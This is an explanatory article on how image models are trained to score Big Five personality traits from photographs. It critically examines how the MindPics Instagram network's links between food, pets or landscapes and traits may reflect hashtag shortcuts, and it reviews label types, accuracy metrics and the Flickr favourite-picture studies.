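# Food, Pets and Landscapes as Stand-ins for Personality in Image Models

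## How models are trained to read personality from photographs

Personality recognition from images is a branch of computer vision in which a model takes a photograph or short video and scores the personality of either the person shown or the person who posted it. In *Deep Inference of Personality Traits by Integrating Image and Word Use*, Cucurull, Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) trained one such network on Instagram photographs, then looked for the images that scored highest on its "high conscientiousness" output. Most showed food, especially healthy food.

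A network that links photographs of vegetables to careful people has no person in the picture to judge. It may still have found a real pattern, since careful people may well cook and photograph more vegetables, or it may only have sorted pictures by subject. Telling which requires knowing where the labels came from, what the network could recognise before it was trained on personality, and how its developers evaluated it. Researchers outside computer vision already use personality scores taken from photographs. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, use Big Five scores of this kind to study occupations and wages, and they note that companies increasingly screen people with them.

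### The Big Five

Nearly all of this work describes personality with the Big Five, a model from trait psychology. A trait here is a habitual pattern of behaviour, thought and emotion that stays relatively stable over time, and the model places each person somewhere along five continuous dimensions. Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2018), in *First Impressions*, a survey of the field, describe the two ends of each dimension roughly like this:

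| Trait | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | imagination, curiosity, creativity | shallowness, imperceptiveness |
| Conscientiousness | organisation, thoroughness, reliability | carelessness, negligence |
| Extraversion | talkativeness, assertiveness, activity | silence, passivity, reserve |
| Agreeableness | kindness, trust, warmth | hostility, selfishness, distrust |
| Neuroticism | emotional instability, anxiety, moodiness | emotional stability |

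### Three kinds of label

A model of this sort learns from examples that come with an answer, called a label. It learns to predict whatever the label measures, so two models that both output "conscientiousness" may be predicting quite different things.

A self-reported trait is a score from a questionnaire in which people describe themselves. Segalin, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality*, had questionnaire scores and one profile picture for each of 11,736 Facebook users. Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, collected face photographs and answers to a 75-item questionnaire, with fifteen items per trait, from Russian-speaking volunteers, of whom 12,447 remained after screening. Psychologists rely on self-report more than on any other method, but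 the scores are noisy. In the Russian data, the internal consistency of the items (where 1 is perfect) was about 0.92 for neuroticism and about 0.72 for openness. This noise limits how well any model can predict the scores from a picture.

An attributed trait, also called apparent personality, is a score that strangers gave a person after seeing photographs or video of them. Jacques Junior and colleagues write behaviour as a function of the person and the situation, $B = f(P, S)$, and apparent personality as a function of the person, the situation and the observer, $A = f(P, S, O)$. The observer's culture, gender and stereotypes about faces all affect the label.

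Many studies take their attributed traits from one dataset, called First Impressions. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) describes it in detail. It holds 10,000 clips of about fifteen seconds, cut from more than 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. Around 2,500 crowd workers saw the clips in pairs and chose which person showed each trait more, for example who was more organized (as opposed to sloppy) or more friendly (as opposed to reserved). A statistical model then turned 321,684 such pairs into scores. It gives each clip $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that workers choose clip $i$ over clip $j$ with probability $e^{s_i}/(e^{s_i}+e^{s_j})$. The strengths that best fit the workers' choices become the labels.

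So one pair of adjectives stands in for fifteen items in the Russian questionnaire. Studies also sometimes assign the same adjective to different traits. "Friendly" marks extraversion in First Impressions, but Segalin and colleagues list it under agreeableness. Escalante and colleagues had twelve people judge the same 100 pairs and found that they agreed more than chance on every trait, most on who looked organized and least on who looked imaginative.

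Strangers' impressions of a person's personality agree only weakly with that person's self-description. Kachur and colleagues cite meta-analytic correlations between −0.01 and 0.29 for strangers, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 for relatives and colleagues. Models also predict strangers' impressions more accurately than self-descriptions. Segalin and colleagues report an earlier experiment on 300 Flickr users, in which a network using the pictures each user had marked as favourites averaged 54% accuracy on self-reported traits and 65% on traits attributed by strangers. This gap is to be expected, because the strangers had based their judgements on those same pictures.

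The third kind of label, derived from tags, involves no measurement of the person. In an earlier study of blogs, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni had found that bloggers who scored high on conscientiousness wrote "vegetables" and "routine" more often, and those who scored low on extraversion wrote "cats" and "knitting" more often. Cucurull and colleagues searched Instagram for photographs posted with these words and labelled each picture by its word. A photograph tagged "vegetables" became an example of high conscientiousness, whoever had taken it. Strictly, the label measures only the presence of the word. It indicates the person's trait only if the correlation among bloggers also holds for people who tag photographs and is strong enough to be informative about a single picture.

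### Training, step by step

The process usually starts with a network already trained to recognise objects. The standard training set is ImageNet, and the version Segalin and colleagues used has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values and passes through a stack of layers. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to more abstract patterns. The last layer before the output condenses the picture into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the best network that Cucurull and colleagues tried. For each category, the output layer multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results.

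The researchers then remove that output layer and attach a new one. Cucurull and colleagues gave theirs two outputs per trait, "high" and "low", and converted each pair into probabilities that sum to one. If the labels are continuous scores, the new layer needs only one output per trait.

During fitting, the network processes a batch of labelled images, and an error function compares its outputs with the labels. For a high/low choice, the usual error is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. This error is about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9. An optimisation procedure called stochastic gradient descent then adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats many times. Cucurull and colleagues trained on 80% of their images in this way and tested on the other 20%. Segalin and colleagues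 instead left the object network unchanged and used the 4,096 numbers just before its output as features.

If anything, this procedure steers the network away from the person. The inherited numbers let a simple weighted sum tell 1,000 kinds of thing apart, and the new output layer is another weighted sum of the same numbers, so a rule such as "food means high conscientiousness" needs little more than new weights. No ready-made feature for being organised exists, so the network would have to build one from subtler evidence. Cucurull and colleagues also let the new layer change ten times as fast as the inherited ones, which favours reusing the inherited features. The same eight-layer network averaged 63.4% accuracy from a random start and 69.4% after ImageNet training. Better features for objects and scenes made the tag-derived labels easier to predict, though the gain alone does not show which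 features were responsible.

A network's initial training affects which features it can easily use later. Kachur and colleagues first trained their network to tell individuals apart, using about two million face photographs. They cropped every picture to the face and converted it to greyscale, which removed most of the background, such as kitchens and pets. They acknowledge that lighting, hairstyle, head angle and picture quality may still have contributed to the results, since people choose the photographs they upload.

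### Proxies and shortcuts

A proxy is visible content that a model uses in place of the trait it is said to detect. In the Instagram network, food was a proxy for conscientiousness. A proxy may or may not be a good substitute for the trait. A shortcut is a rule that works on the data a model was trained and tested on but fails when the conditions change.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate shortcut learning by training a plain network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when the layout changed, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned positions and ignored shapes, since nothing in the training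 data indicated that shape was what mattered.

From this they build a nested classification of the rules a network might learn. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training images but not new images from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut passes both checks and fails only on data from a different source, where the intended rule would still work. The usual test, a random split into training and test images, therefore cannot expose a shortcut, because both sets have the same quirks. In another of their examples, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

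Geirhos and colleagues point to four influences on whether a network relies on the position or the token: the architecture, the training data, the error function and the optimisation. The common error function for classification does little to make a network learn more once it has a simple predictor that works, and gradient descent tends towards simple functions. More data seldom helps, because a larger collection usually has the same regularities. Bombari and Mondelli work out part of this mathematically in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025). In their analysis, the simplicity of a misleading feature corresponds to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, which is how much the feature varies along its strongest direction. They also prove a trade-off which implies that learning the misleading correlation can improve results on test data that resemble the training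 data, and so raise the score that researchers report.

Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology to caution against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its performance well enough. For the food pictures, the simpler explanation is that the network recognises food.

### Three senses of "spurious"

Researchers often call a link like the one between vegetables and conscientiousness spurious, and they can mean quite different things by it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers to see how they use the word. In statistics a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, which arises by chance or because some third thing drives both variables. Only 12 of the papers used it in causal terms. In 126 the complaint was that the correlation would not hold on new data, and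 in 104 that it had no relevance to the task. (Smaller groups objected that a human would not use the correlation, or that using it does harm.)

A link can be spurious in the causal sense and still be stable. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since both follow the phase of the moon, but someone could still predict the tide from the moonlight reasonably well.

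The link between cat photographs and personality can also be spurious in one sense but not in another. Suppose reserved people spend more evenings at home and so take more pictures of their cats. The trait then helps cause the pictures, so the link is not spurious in the causal sense, even though pasting a cat into someone's photograph would not change their temperament. The link may still be unstable, because a rule learned on Instagram would be useless on a professional networking site, where hardly anyone posts cats. If age instead drives both the reserve and the cat pictures, the link is non-causal, but the pictures still predict reserve equally well if the link holds in every country and on every platform. Relevance depends on what the user wants to know. Cat pictures are fair evidence for someone studying posting habits, but not for an employer who bought software to assess faces.

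Tag-derived labels can also produce spurious associations in the narrow sense, meaning links between image content and label that come from how researchers gathered or labelled the data. "Cats" was one of the search words for low extraversion, so cat pictures were bound to be common in that class whatever cat owners are like. Associations of this kind are the least informative about people.

### How researchers score the predictions

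The simplest way to measure a model's accuracy is to split people at the median trait score into "high" and "low" halves and count how often the model picks the right half. Guessing gives 50%. Many people score close to the median, where the difference between high and low means little, so some studies keep only the top and bottom quarters. Segalin and colleagues used both methods, but split at the mean instead of the median in the first. Keeping only the outer quarters makes the task easier, and the result does not apply to the middle half of the population.

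Correlation uses the whole range of scores and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the predictions have no linear relation to the labels. Kachur and colleagues reached an average correlation of 0.243 on self-reported traits, which they say means the model correctly ranks two randomly chosen people 58% of the time. That percentage follows from the standard formula for normally distributed scores, $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. Squaring the correlation shows that the predictions account for about 6% of the variance in the trait.

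The third measure, common in work on First Impressions, goes by the name of accuracy but is one minus the mean absolute error:

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |t_i - p_i|$$

where $t_i$ is the label of clip $i$ and $p_i$ the prediction. The labels run from 0 to 1 and crowd towards the middle, and this makes the measure very forgiving. Take four clips with labels 0.36, 0.44, 0.60 and 0.68. Their average is 0.52. A "model" that ignores the video and answers 0.52 every time is off by 0.16, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.16, or 0.12 on average, and so scores 88%. The real data behave in the same way. Ras, Dotsch and colleagues (2019), in *Background Hardly Matters*, a study of what networks take from faces and from backgrounds, found that the mean of the training scores already achieves an error of 0.12. They also saw models combine a very high accuracy of this kind with a very low correlation, above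 all on agreeableness, where the labels hardly vary.

Against that floor the published figures look different. The baseline models in Escalante and colleagues average between 0.884, for one that used only word counts from the transcript, and 0.912, for one that combined transcript, sound and picture. The first is barely better than a constant. The second cuts the error from about 0.12 to about 0.09, which is a real improvement of roughly a quarter, and a reader who sees "91% accuracy" would hardly guess it. (Escalante and colleagues also print a formula that divides the error by that of the average prediction, so that a constant would score zero. Their trait results are almost certainly on the plain scale, since on the other one even the word counts would have removed nearly nine tenths of the error.)

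A model's predictions can match the labels closely without showing what in the image produced them. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Prejudice*, tested this on 27 vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, so they need no new output layer. Each model was given clips from First Impressions, rated the five traits on a five-point scale, and answered multiple-choice questions about the behaviour on screen, such as when an expression changed. Across all the models, 51% of the correct ratings came without correct answers about the cues; for the best closed models the share was about 15%. Some of the questions require identifying a precise moment or region of the frame, which a fair judge of character might never need to do, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the rating was a guess. A wrong answer also doesn't show what the model relied on instead.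 It could have been a smile, which Kang and colleagues suggest a model may equate with agreeableness, or something else in the frame.

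## A network that tied food, pets and landscapes to traits

Cucurull and colleagues looked for the highest-scoring pictures at both ends of all five traits. They call the Instagram photographs they collected MindPics. The work had a commercial side. In a five-month project in 2016, the company Visual Tagging used a personality model of this kind to tell brands who their fans were and what those fans cared about, according to *When a Profile is worth more than a Thousand of Hashtags*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's website for research results.

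### Where the labels came from

Yarkoni, whose study of blogs supplied the search words, compared bloggers' questionnaire scores with how often they used each of more than 5,000 common words. The analysis included only the 406 blogs with at least 50,000 words. A correlation counted only if chance would produce one that strong less than once in a thousand tests. With so many words, about five per trait should pass by chance. For openness, 393 words passed, compared with 110 for agreeableness, 24 for neuroticism, 20 for extraversion and 13 for conscientiousness, so the evidence is weakest for the conscientiousness words.

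For each trait, Cucurull and colleagues used eleven words to mark the high end and eleven to mark the low end, and described these as the words that correlate most with the trait. The group's follow-up paper, *Personality Trait Analysis in Social Networks Based on Weakly Supervised Learning* (Rodríguez, Velazquez and colleagues, 2020), instead describes the same words as a random selection from those Yarkoni had identified.

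"Vegetables", "snack" and "routine" are on the MindPics list for high conscientiousness, but none of them is among Yarkoni's thirteen words for that trait. They correlate with orderliness (0.25 for "vegetables"), one of the six narrower traits, called facets, that make up conscientiousness. Orderliness also correlates with "tbsp", "garlic", "carrots", "melted" and "salad", so the orderly bloggers seem to have been posting recipes. Writing down quantities and steps is a believable habit for an orderly person, but a photograph with the hashtag "vegetables" may just as well come from a restaurant, a market stall or a weight-loss account.

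Cucurull and colleagues kept about 1,100 pictures per word, for a total of 121,000, or roughly 24,000 per trait. Two of the words each marked two traits. "Lazy" marked low extraversion and high neuroticism, and "stupid" marked low conscientiousness and low agreeableness.

### Accuracy by network and trait

The researchers tried two network designs, AlexNet with eight layers and ResNet with fifty. With each, they compared training a separate network for every trait with training one shared network for all five. In the shared network, each trait's outputs were trained only on pictures collected with that trait's words, so a picture from the neuroticism set affected only the neuroticism outputs. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each version put on the correct side of a trait. The two sides were the same size, so guessing would score 50%.

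| Network | O | C | E | A | N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, random start, separate | 61.6 | 62.9 | 63.4 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 62.9 |
| AlexNet, random start, shared | 62.3 | 63.5 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet start, separate | 67.8 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet start, shared | 66.9 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| ResNet, ImageNet start, separate | 69.5 | 72.8 | 76.9 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 71.7 |
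| ResNet, ImageNet start, shared | 69.8 | 72.4 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 71.9 |

Earlier training on ImageNet's objects added ten percentage points for extraversion in the shared AlexNet, but only four for neuroticism. The extraversion words nearly all name things, people and places that someone can photograph ("restaurant", "pool", "cats", "computer"), so it helps if the network already recognises objects. Neuroticism had the best score of the five traits when the network started from random weights. A likely reason is that the low end of its word list includes "sunset" and "mountain", and a network can pick out sunsets and open landscapes by colour and layout without recognising any objects.

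In other settings too, everyday image labels seem to capture extraversion more readily than any other trait. *Expected most of the results, but some others...surprised me* (2021) examined two commercial services that attach descriptive tags to pictures and found that the tags for users' profile images mostly concerned extraversion.

Cucurull and colleagues compared their results with four earlier studies, two using text and two using images. The MindPics network's 71.9% is higher than the image studies' averages of 65.2% and 68.0%, but the percentages do not measure the same thing. Those studies predicted people's trait scores, while the network predicted which list a hashtag came from. The same problem affects the claim in the CORDIS project summary that image results for neuroticism were even more accurate than results from text alone. In the published comparison, the best image figure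 for neuroticism (70.3%) is well above one text study's (42.8%) and just below the other's (70.5%).

### The highest-scoring pictures

Maximally activating images are the images that give a chosen output of a network its highest values. Cucurull and colleagues found them by running all the MindPics through the network and selecting the pictures with the highest values for one output, such as "high extraversion". Four fifths of the MindPics were training pictures, so the network may have been trained on some of the selected pictures and their labels.

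The table sets what they saw beside the closest words on the list for the same end of the same trait.

| Trait and end | Highest-scoring pictures | Closest words on the list |
|---|---|---|
| High openness | books, the moon, the sky | "literature", "novel", "moon", "sky" |
| Low openness | pictures about love | "loves", "hubby", "anniversary" |
| High conscientiousness | food, especially healthy food | "vegetables", "snack" |
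| Low conscientiousness | people | "soldier", "drunk", "fool" |
| High extraversion | large groups of people | "crowd", "concert", "party" |
| Low extraversion | cats, books, knitting | "cats", "books", "knitting" |
| High agreeableness | flowers | "spring", "summer", "beautiful" |
| Low agreeableness | text, naked torsos | "porn", "sexual", "idiot" |
| High neuroticism | pets | none |
| Low neuroticism | landscapes, sunsets | "mountain", "sunset", "road" |

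For low extraversion, the pictures show exactly what the search words name. In other cases the link is slightly less direct. No word on the agreeableness list names a flower, but people post flowers under "spring" and "beautiful". Pictures of text may be the jokes and slogans that people post under "idiot" or "excuse".

Cucurull and colleagues also looked at how the network arranges these pictures internally. They took the 2,048 numbers behind the outputs for each picture and used t-SNE to draw a flat map that places pictures with similar numbers close together. High and low pictures mostly landed in separate areas. That is close to guaranteed, because the outputs are weighted sums of those same numbers and the researchers had chosen pictures with extreme outputs. The map for high openness is more informative because it shows separate groups for books and writing, the moon, and landscapes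 and sky. If the network had found a common quality in pictures by open people, the pictures would be expected to form a single group. The three groups match "literature", "moon" and "sky", which suggests that the network learned several subjects and linked each one to high openness.

The researchers take the pictures as support for their model, noting that psychologists define conscientiousness by self-discipline and dutifulness, and that vegetables and people exercising fit this description. They do fit, but Yarkoni's correlations and the choice of search words had placed vegetables among the images for conscientiousness before any network processed a photograph.

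### Pets and high neuroticism

The pictures that scored highest for neuroticism were of pets, although none of the words for high neuroticism names an animal. Those words are "annoying", "ashamed", "awful", "horrible", "lazy", "sick", "stress", "stressful", "terrible", "upset" and "worse".

The tag "lazy" may explain the link between pets and neuroticism. People who photograph a cat asleep on a sofa may well add that hashtag, and "sick" or "annoying" could bring in a few more animals. The network would then have learned from the neuroticism pictures themselves that pets appear more often under words of complaint than under "county" or "southern".

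The neuroticism set may also have contained few pets. The researchers picked the top pictures from all 121,000, including about 1,100 collected under "cats" for the extraversion set. The neuroticism outputs were never trained on those pictures but still produce values for them. If the network learned mainly that landscapes mean low neuroticism, it would give high values to whatever looks least like a landscape, which could well include a furry close-up taken indoors. But this doesn't explain why pets ranked above plates of food or pages of books, which look no more like landscapes than cats do.

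Nobody has tested either explanation. A simple check would be to list the hashtags of the top-ranked pet pictures. If most carry "lazy", the network learned about pets from that tag, and if most carry "cats", the pictures reached the top without any training on that trait. Retraining the network without the "lazy" pictures would be a stronger test. Neither test would show whether pet owners differ in neuroticism, which only studies that measure people's traits can address.

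### What the highest-scoring pictures leave out

The maps used about fifty pictures per trait, or one in every 2,400. The features that determine the network's output for such extreme pictures may not determine it for ordinary ones. A network could rate a plate of salad very high in conscientiousness because of the food, but sort thousands of street scenes and selfies by brightness, filters or the number of faces, and salads would still fill the top of the list. The network also makes most of its errors on middling pictures, where its two outputs are nearly equal, and the top of the list gives no information about those.

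Even for the winners, the pictures share more than their subject. Photographs of healthy food tend to be bright, close and taken from above, and any of these properties could partly explain why the network tied them to a trait. Separating these effects would require edited pictures, such as the same plate in dim light.

The researchers judged the pictures by eye and did not count them, and their descriptions vary slightly. In 2018 the winners for low conscientiousness were mostly people. Rodríguez and colleagues, using the same procedure, report alcohol, guns and people, and their abstract mentions injuries. These descriptions all fit "drunk", "soldier" and "bang", but a count by category, with a random sample of MindPics for comparison, would be much better evidence. The comparison is important because some subjects are common across Instagram. Cucurull and colleagues cite an analysis that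 sorted Instagram pictures into eight main categories, including friends, food, pets and captioned pictures, and all four appear among the winners.

### How much accuracy tag recognition can explain

The winners suggest that the network recognises the subjects of some hashtags. A small calculation shows whether this could be enough for 71.9% accuracy. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the network recognises the subject of a share $s$ of a trait's words, puts 95% of the pictures with those words on the correct side, and guesses on all the others. Its accuracy is then

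$$0.95s + 0.5(1-s)$$

Setting this equal to 0.719 gives $s \approx 0.49$, or about 5.4 of the eleven words at each end. The network could reach the published average without having learned anything about "persistence", "enough" or "implore".

For extraversion, the published 77.7% would require about 13.5 of the 22 words to name something a camera can capture. On a generous count, 18 do. The exceptions are "enough", "interest", "lazy" and "minor".

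Neuroticism looks like a counterexample. Only four of its words clearly name something visible ("mountain", "sunset", "road" and "ground"), and the formula then gives 58%, well below the actual 69.6%. But guessing on everything else is a poor strategy when all the recognisable words are at the same end. A network that answers "low" to landscapes and "high" to everything else gets every high picture right, provided none of them looks like a landscape, and it also gets 95% of the pictures under four of the eleven low words:

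$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{4}{11} \times 0.95 \approx 0.67$$

The rule gets most of the way to 69.6% without any information about neurotic people, or even about the words for high neuroticism.

The calculation shows only that recognising subjects could produce the published scores. Accuracy for each hashtag would settle much of the question, but Cucurull and colleagues report it only for each trait. If the network recognises subjects, it should be nearly always right on "cats" and "vegetables" and close to chance on "persistence" and "enough". If it responds to something subtler about the people behind the pictures, accuracy should be more even across hashtags. The researchers note that abstract tags bring in very mixed pictures, and that pictures of text and of people appear at both ends of openness, which suggests that accuracy is uneven.

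### From a picture back to a person

Among Yarkoni's bloggers, the correlation between using the word "cats" and extraversion was −0.20. A second illustration shows where this correlation fits in the chain from image to word to trait.

Suppose the network's score correlates at 0.9 with the presence of the hashtag "cats", which would be very good recognition. Suppose also that the picture carries no information about the person's extraversion beyond what the word carries. Under this independence assumption the correlations multiply, and leaving out the minus sign,

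$$r_{\text{image,trait}} = r_{\text{image,word}} \times r_{\text{word,trait}} = 0.9 \times 0.20 = 0.18$$

A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variance in extraversion. Predictions with that correlation would put two random people in the right order about 56% of the time, according to the ranking formula used for the Russian face data.

Even this is too optimistic for a single photograph. Yarkoni's figure is based on how often a person used a word over a whole blog, and the blogs averaged about 115,000 words over two years. For rarer words, the frequencies in two random halves of the same blog correlated at only about 0.4 to 0.6, so a single hashtag must be a much poorer guide to a person's habits. If the correlation between one hashtag and the habit is 0.3 (an invented and probably generous figure), the product falls to 0.054. The picture then accounts for 0.3% of the variance,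 and using it to rank two people would give the right order 52% of the time. Yarkoni's −0.20 is also likely to be somewhat inflated, because "cats" was listed for being among the strongest of thousands of correlations. The figure also comes from bloggers, three quarters of them women, writing on a different kind of site.

If the independence assumption fails, the true correlation could be higher than the product. A photograph of a cat may also show a tidy room, a party in the background or an expensive sofa, and such details might reveal something about the owner that the word "cats" leaves out. Cucurull and colleagues accept that one picture conveys only part of a personality and suggest analysing all the images a user has posted. Averaging over hundreds of pictures would measure a person's habits far better than one hashtag can, and different subjects could each add a little information.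 A useful personality estimate from someone's whole account may therefore be possible, but the MindPics accuracy doesn't measure it, since a network could get 95% of the hashtags right and still predict people's personalities at close to chance.

### Whether personality explains both words and pictures

Cucurull and colleagues argue that images and text are related, which makes sense if both depend on a third variable, personality. They describe the network as proof that personality "remains invariant" between text and images.

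As their reading suggests, an extraverted person may well write about parties and also post pictures of them, so that personality makes the words and pictures agree. But the words in MindPics are hashtags attached to the same pictures the network analyses, and people type "sunset" under a photograph because it has a sunset in it. Words and pictures would therefore agree even if everyone on Instagram had the same personality, so the agreement is not evidence for the third variable. The abstract of a later version of the study, *Integrating Vision and Language in Social Networks for Identifying Visual Patterns*, describes the data more accurately, as a correlation between posted images and the personality "estimated from their accompanying texts".

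One way to test the explanation is to break the connection with personality and see whether the accuracy drops. A researcher could split the 22 words for extraversion at random into "high" and "low" groups, so that "cats" and "concert" might both count as high, and train the network again. If it still scored well above 70%, then high scores would not require a connection to personality. However, the real groups are easier to learn than random ones because they have themes, with nightlife at one end and quiet evenings at the other. A fairer comparison would use groups with themes unrelated to personality, such as kitchen words and garden words.

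Leaving whole words out of training would test whether the network has learned anything broader than the words themselves. It could learn conscientiousness from pictures tagged "vegetables", "snack" and "routine", then be tested on pictures tagged "discipline" or "achieved". Success would be some evidence of this, as long as the new pictures do not show the old subjects. A network trained on "vegetables" would probably do well on "salad" too, but only because it recognises food.

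Cucurull and colleagues divided the pictures at random, without keeping each person's pictures together. Someone who posts the same cat on the same sofa every week will then have pictures in both the training and test sets, and the network can score well by memorizing the sofa. This overlap is called data leakage. The paper mentions public pictures from "hundreds of users". Taken literally, that means an average of more than 120 pictures per person, which would make the overlap severe. Another control would be to put all of a person's pictures in the same set. This would remove the overlap, and the drop in accuracy would show how much it had contributed.

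A network could pass all of these controls without detecting personality in people, by learning that indoor scenes go with one group of words and social scenes with another. Connecting its predictions to a person requires trait scores from the people who posted the pictures. The method was designed to avoid collecting those scores because questionnaires are slow and expensive.

### Questionnaires made of pictures

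The group later used questionnaires, though not with the people who had posted the pictures. The 2018 work had led to the idea of replacing written personality tests with visual ones, and Rodríguez and colleagues tried this on 280 adults recruited online. All were under 40, and 90% were men. Each person first answered a standard test of fifty statements, such as "I am the life of the party" or "I like order". Then, for each trait, they chose between a picture that the network had scored very high and one that it had scored very low. The pictures carried the same hashtags as the training set, but the network had not trained on them.

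People tended to choose the picture that matched their own score. Their choice for a trait usually correlated more strongly with their questionnaire score for that trait than with their scores for the others, although extraversion and agreeableness were not fully separated. This is evidence from people whose traits were measured, which the original study lacked. The pattern also held in a group quite unlike Yarkoni's bloggers, who were mostly women and had an average age of 36.

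The result supports a link between personality and a taste for certain subjects. A person who agrees with "I am the life of the party" and then prefers a picture of a party to one of a cat has given much the same answer twice. That is fine in a questionnaire, which is meant to collect self-descriptions. But the network contributes little here, because anyone with Yarkoni's word list could have chosen pictures of a crowd and a cat by hand. Comparing the network's pairs with hand-picked ones would show whether its scores add anything. Some pairs may also have had an obviously respectable answer. If a picture of healthy food appears next to one of guns or alcohol, people who like to present themselves as disciplined on a questionnaire have good reason to choose the food.

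Sang, Zhang and Xu (2016), a research group in Beijing, had already built a visual test that avoids differences in subject. In *Visual BFI*, people choose their favourite from five pictures of the same kind of thing. The researchers started with the questionnaire scores of the 300 Flickr users mentioned earlier and 200 favourite pictures from each. They used a recognition network to identify what the pictures showed, and looked for subjects within which the choice of picture was related to a trait. The final test had five questions per trait. To limit distractions, they took the five options for each question from a cluster of similar pictures, for instance all with faces or all without. People taking this test cannot show that they are quiet by choosing a cat over a crowd, so any connection with personality has to come from differences within a subject, such as colour or composition.

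The connection was much weaker with new people than in the Flickr data. Sang and colleagues recruited 67 online workers and kept the 40 whose results on a short and a long written questionnaire agreed. On a scale from −4 to 4, the picture test differed from the short questionnaire by a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, of about 1.5 points for agreeableness and 2.1 for neuroticism, compared with 1.2 and 1.8 in cross-validation on the Flickr users. Sang and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one but not with always guessing the average, so it is hard to tell whether the test is better than no test. The workers rated their results 5.15 out of 7 for accuracy, but this is mild support at best because people readily accept general descriptions of their own character.

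Two versions of the test agreed with each other better than with the questionnaire, with errors between 0.87 and 1.30. Part of that agreement may come from the scoring, because every result starts at the Flickr users' average and shifts with each choice. The weak match with the questionnaire has several possible explanations, including the small sample and the change from Flickr users to paid workers. It is also roughly what one would expect if most of the link between pictures and personality lies in what the pictures show.

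Both visual tests measure which pictures people prefer from a researcher's selection, and people may post quite different ones. Rodríguez and colleagues leave testing their network on uploaded pictures without the chosen hashtags to future work. CORDIS had described the prototype for analysing posted pictures as "validated" in its report on the 2016 project.

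## Correlations between photo content and personality on social networks

MindPics lacked trait scores for the people who posted the pictures. Other researchers have collected people's pictures together with their questionnaire answers, as Cristani, Vinciarelli and colleagues did with users of the photo-sharing site Flickr in *Unveiling the Multimedia Unconscious* (2013).

### Favourite pictures on Flickr

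Their dataset, PsychoFlickr, contains 60,000 pictures, with 200 favourites from each of the 300 users, who all had paid accounts. Other people had taken the pictures, so a favourite is evidence of a user's taste but provides little evidence of their home or habits. Each user answered a ten-item questionnaire, with two items per trait. Strangers then looked through a user's 200 favourites and answered the same ten items about that user. The first study used eight strangers, while Segalin, Perina and colleagues later used twelve in *The Pictures we Like are our Image* and averaged their ratings. Each user therefore has a self-reported and an attributed score on each trait.

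Cristani and colleagues described the pictures by their colour, texture and composition, and by the objects and faces that detectors found in them. They then predicted each user's scores with a model fitted to the other 299 users. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Trait | Self-reported | Attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.49 |
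| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Neuroticism | 0.12 | 0.54 |

The figures in the self-reported column are too high because the researchers tried the model with various settings and averaged only the statistically significant results. All the results for attributed traits were significant, but only 7% of those for self-reported neuroticism were. With better methods, Segalin and colleagues reached 0.68 on their best attributed trait and 0.26 on their best self-reported one. The neural networks described earlier showed the same gap.

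As noted earlier, the judges had only those same pictures to go on, whereas the users answered from a lifetime of other evidence. Averaging the judges' ratings also makes attributed traits easier to predict. Segalin and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in single ratings the judges shared, and found 0.28 for extraversion and 0.08 for openness. If $\alpha$ is that share, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ judges:

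$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

With twelve judges, this comes to 0.82 for extraversion and 0.51 for openness, which were the easiest and hardest attributed traits to predict. Each self-reported score is based on only two questionnaire items.

The judges fairly clearly relied on faces and colour. Attributed extraversion correlated at 0.53 with the number of faces in a user's favourites. In a random sample of pictures from users rated as extraverted, 80% showed people, compared with 17% for users rated as introverted. Attributed neuroticism correlated at −0.55 with colour saturation, so the judges took a liking for grey, muted pictures as a sign of anxiety. These correlations measure cue use, or how strongly judges rely on a visible sign. Cue validity, the sign's relation to the person's measured trait, was far weaker. Of the correlations between picture features and attributed traits,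 48.5% were significant at the 5% level, compared with 8.3% for self-reported traits and the 5% expected by chance. A model can predict attributed scores well by learning to associate faces with extraversion and muted colours with neuroticism, whether or not these associations hold for the users' measured traits.

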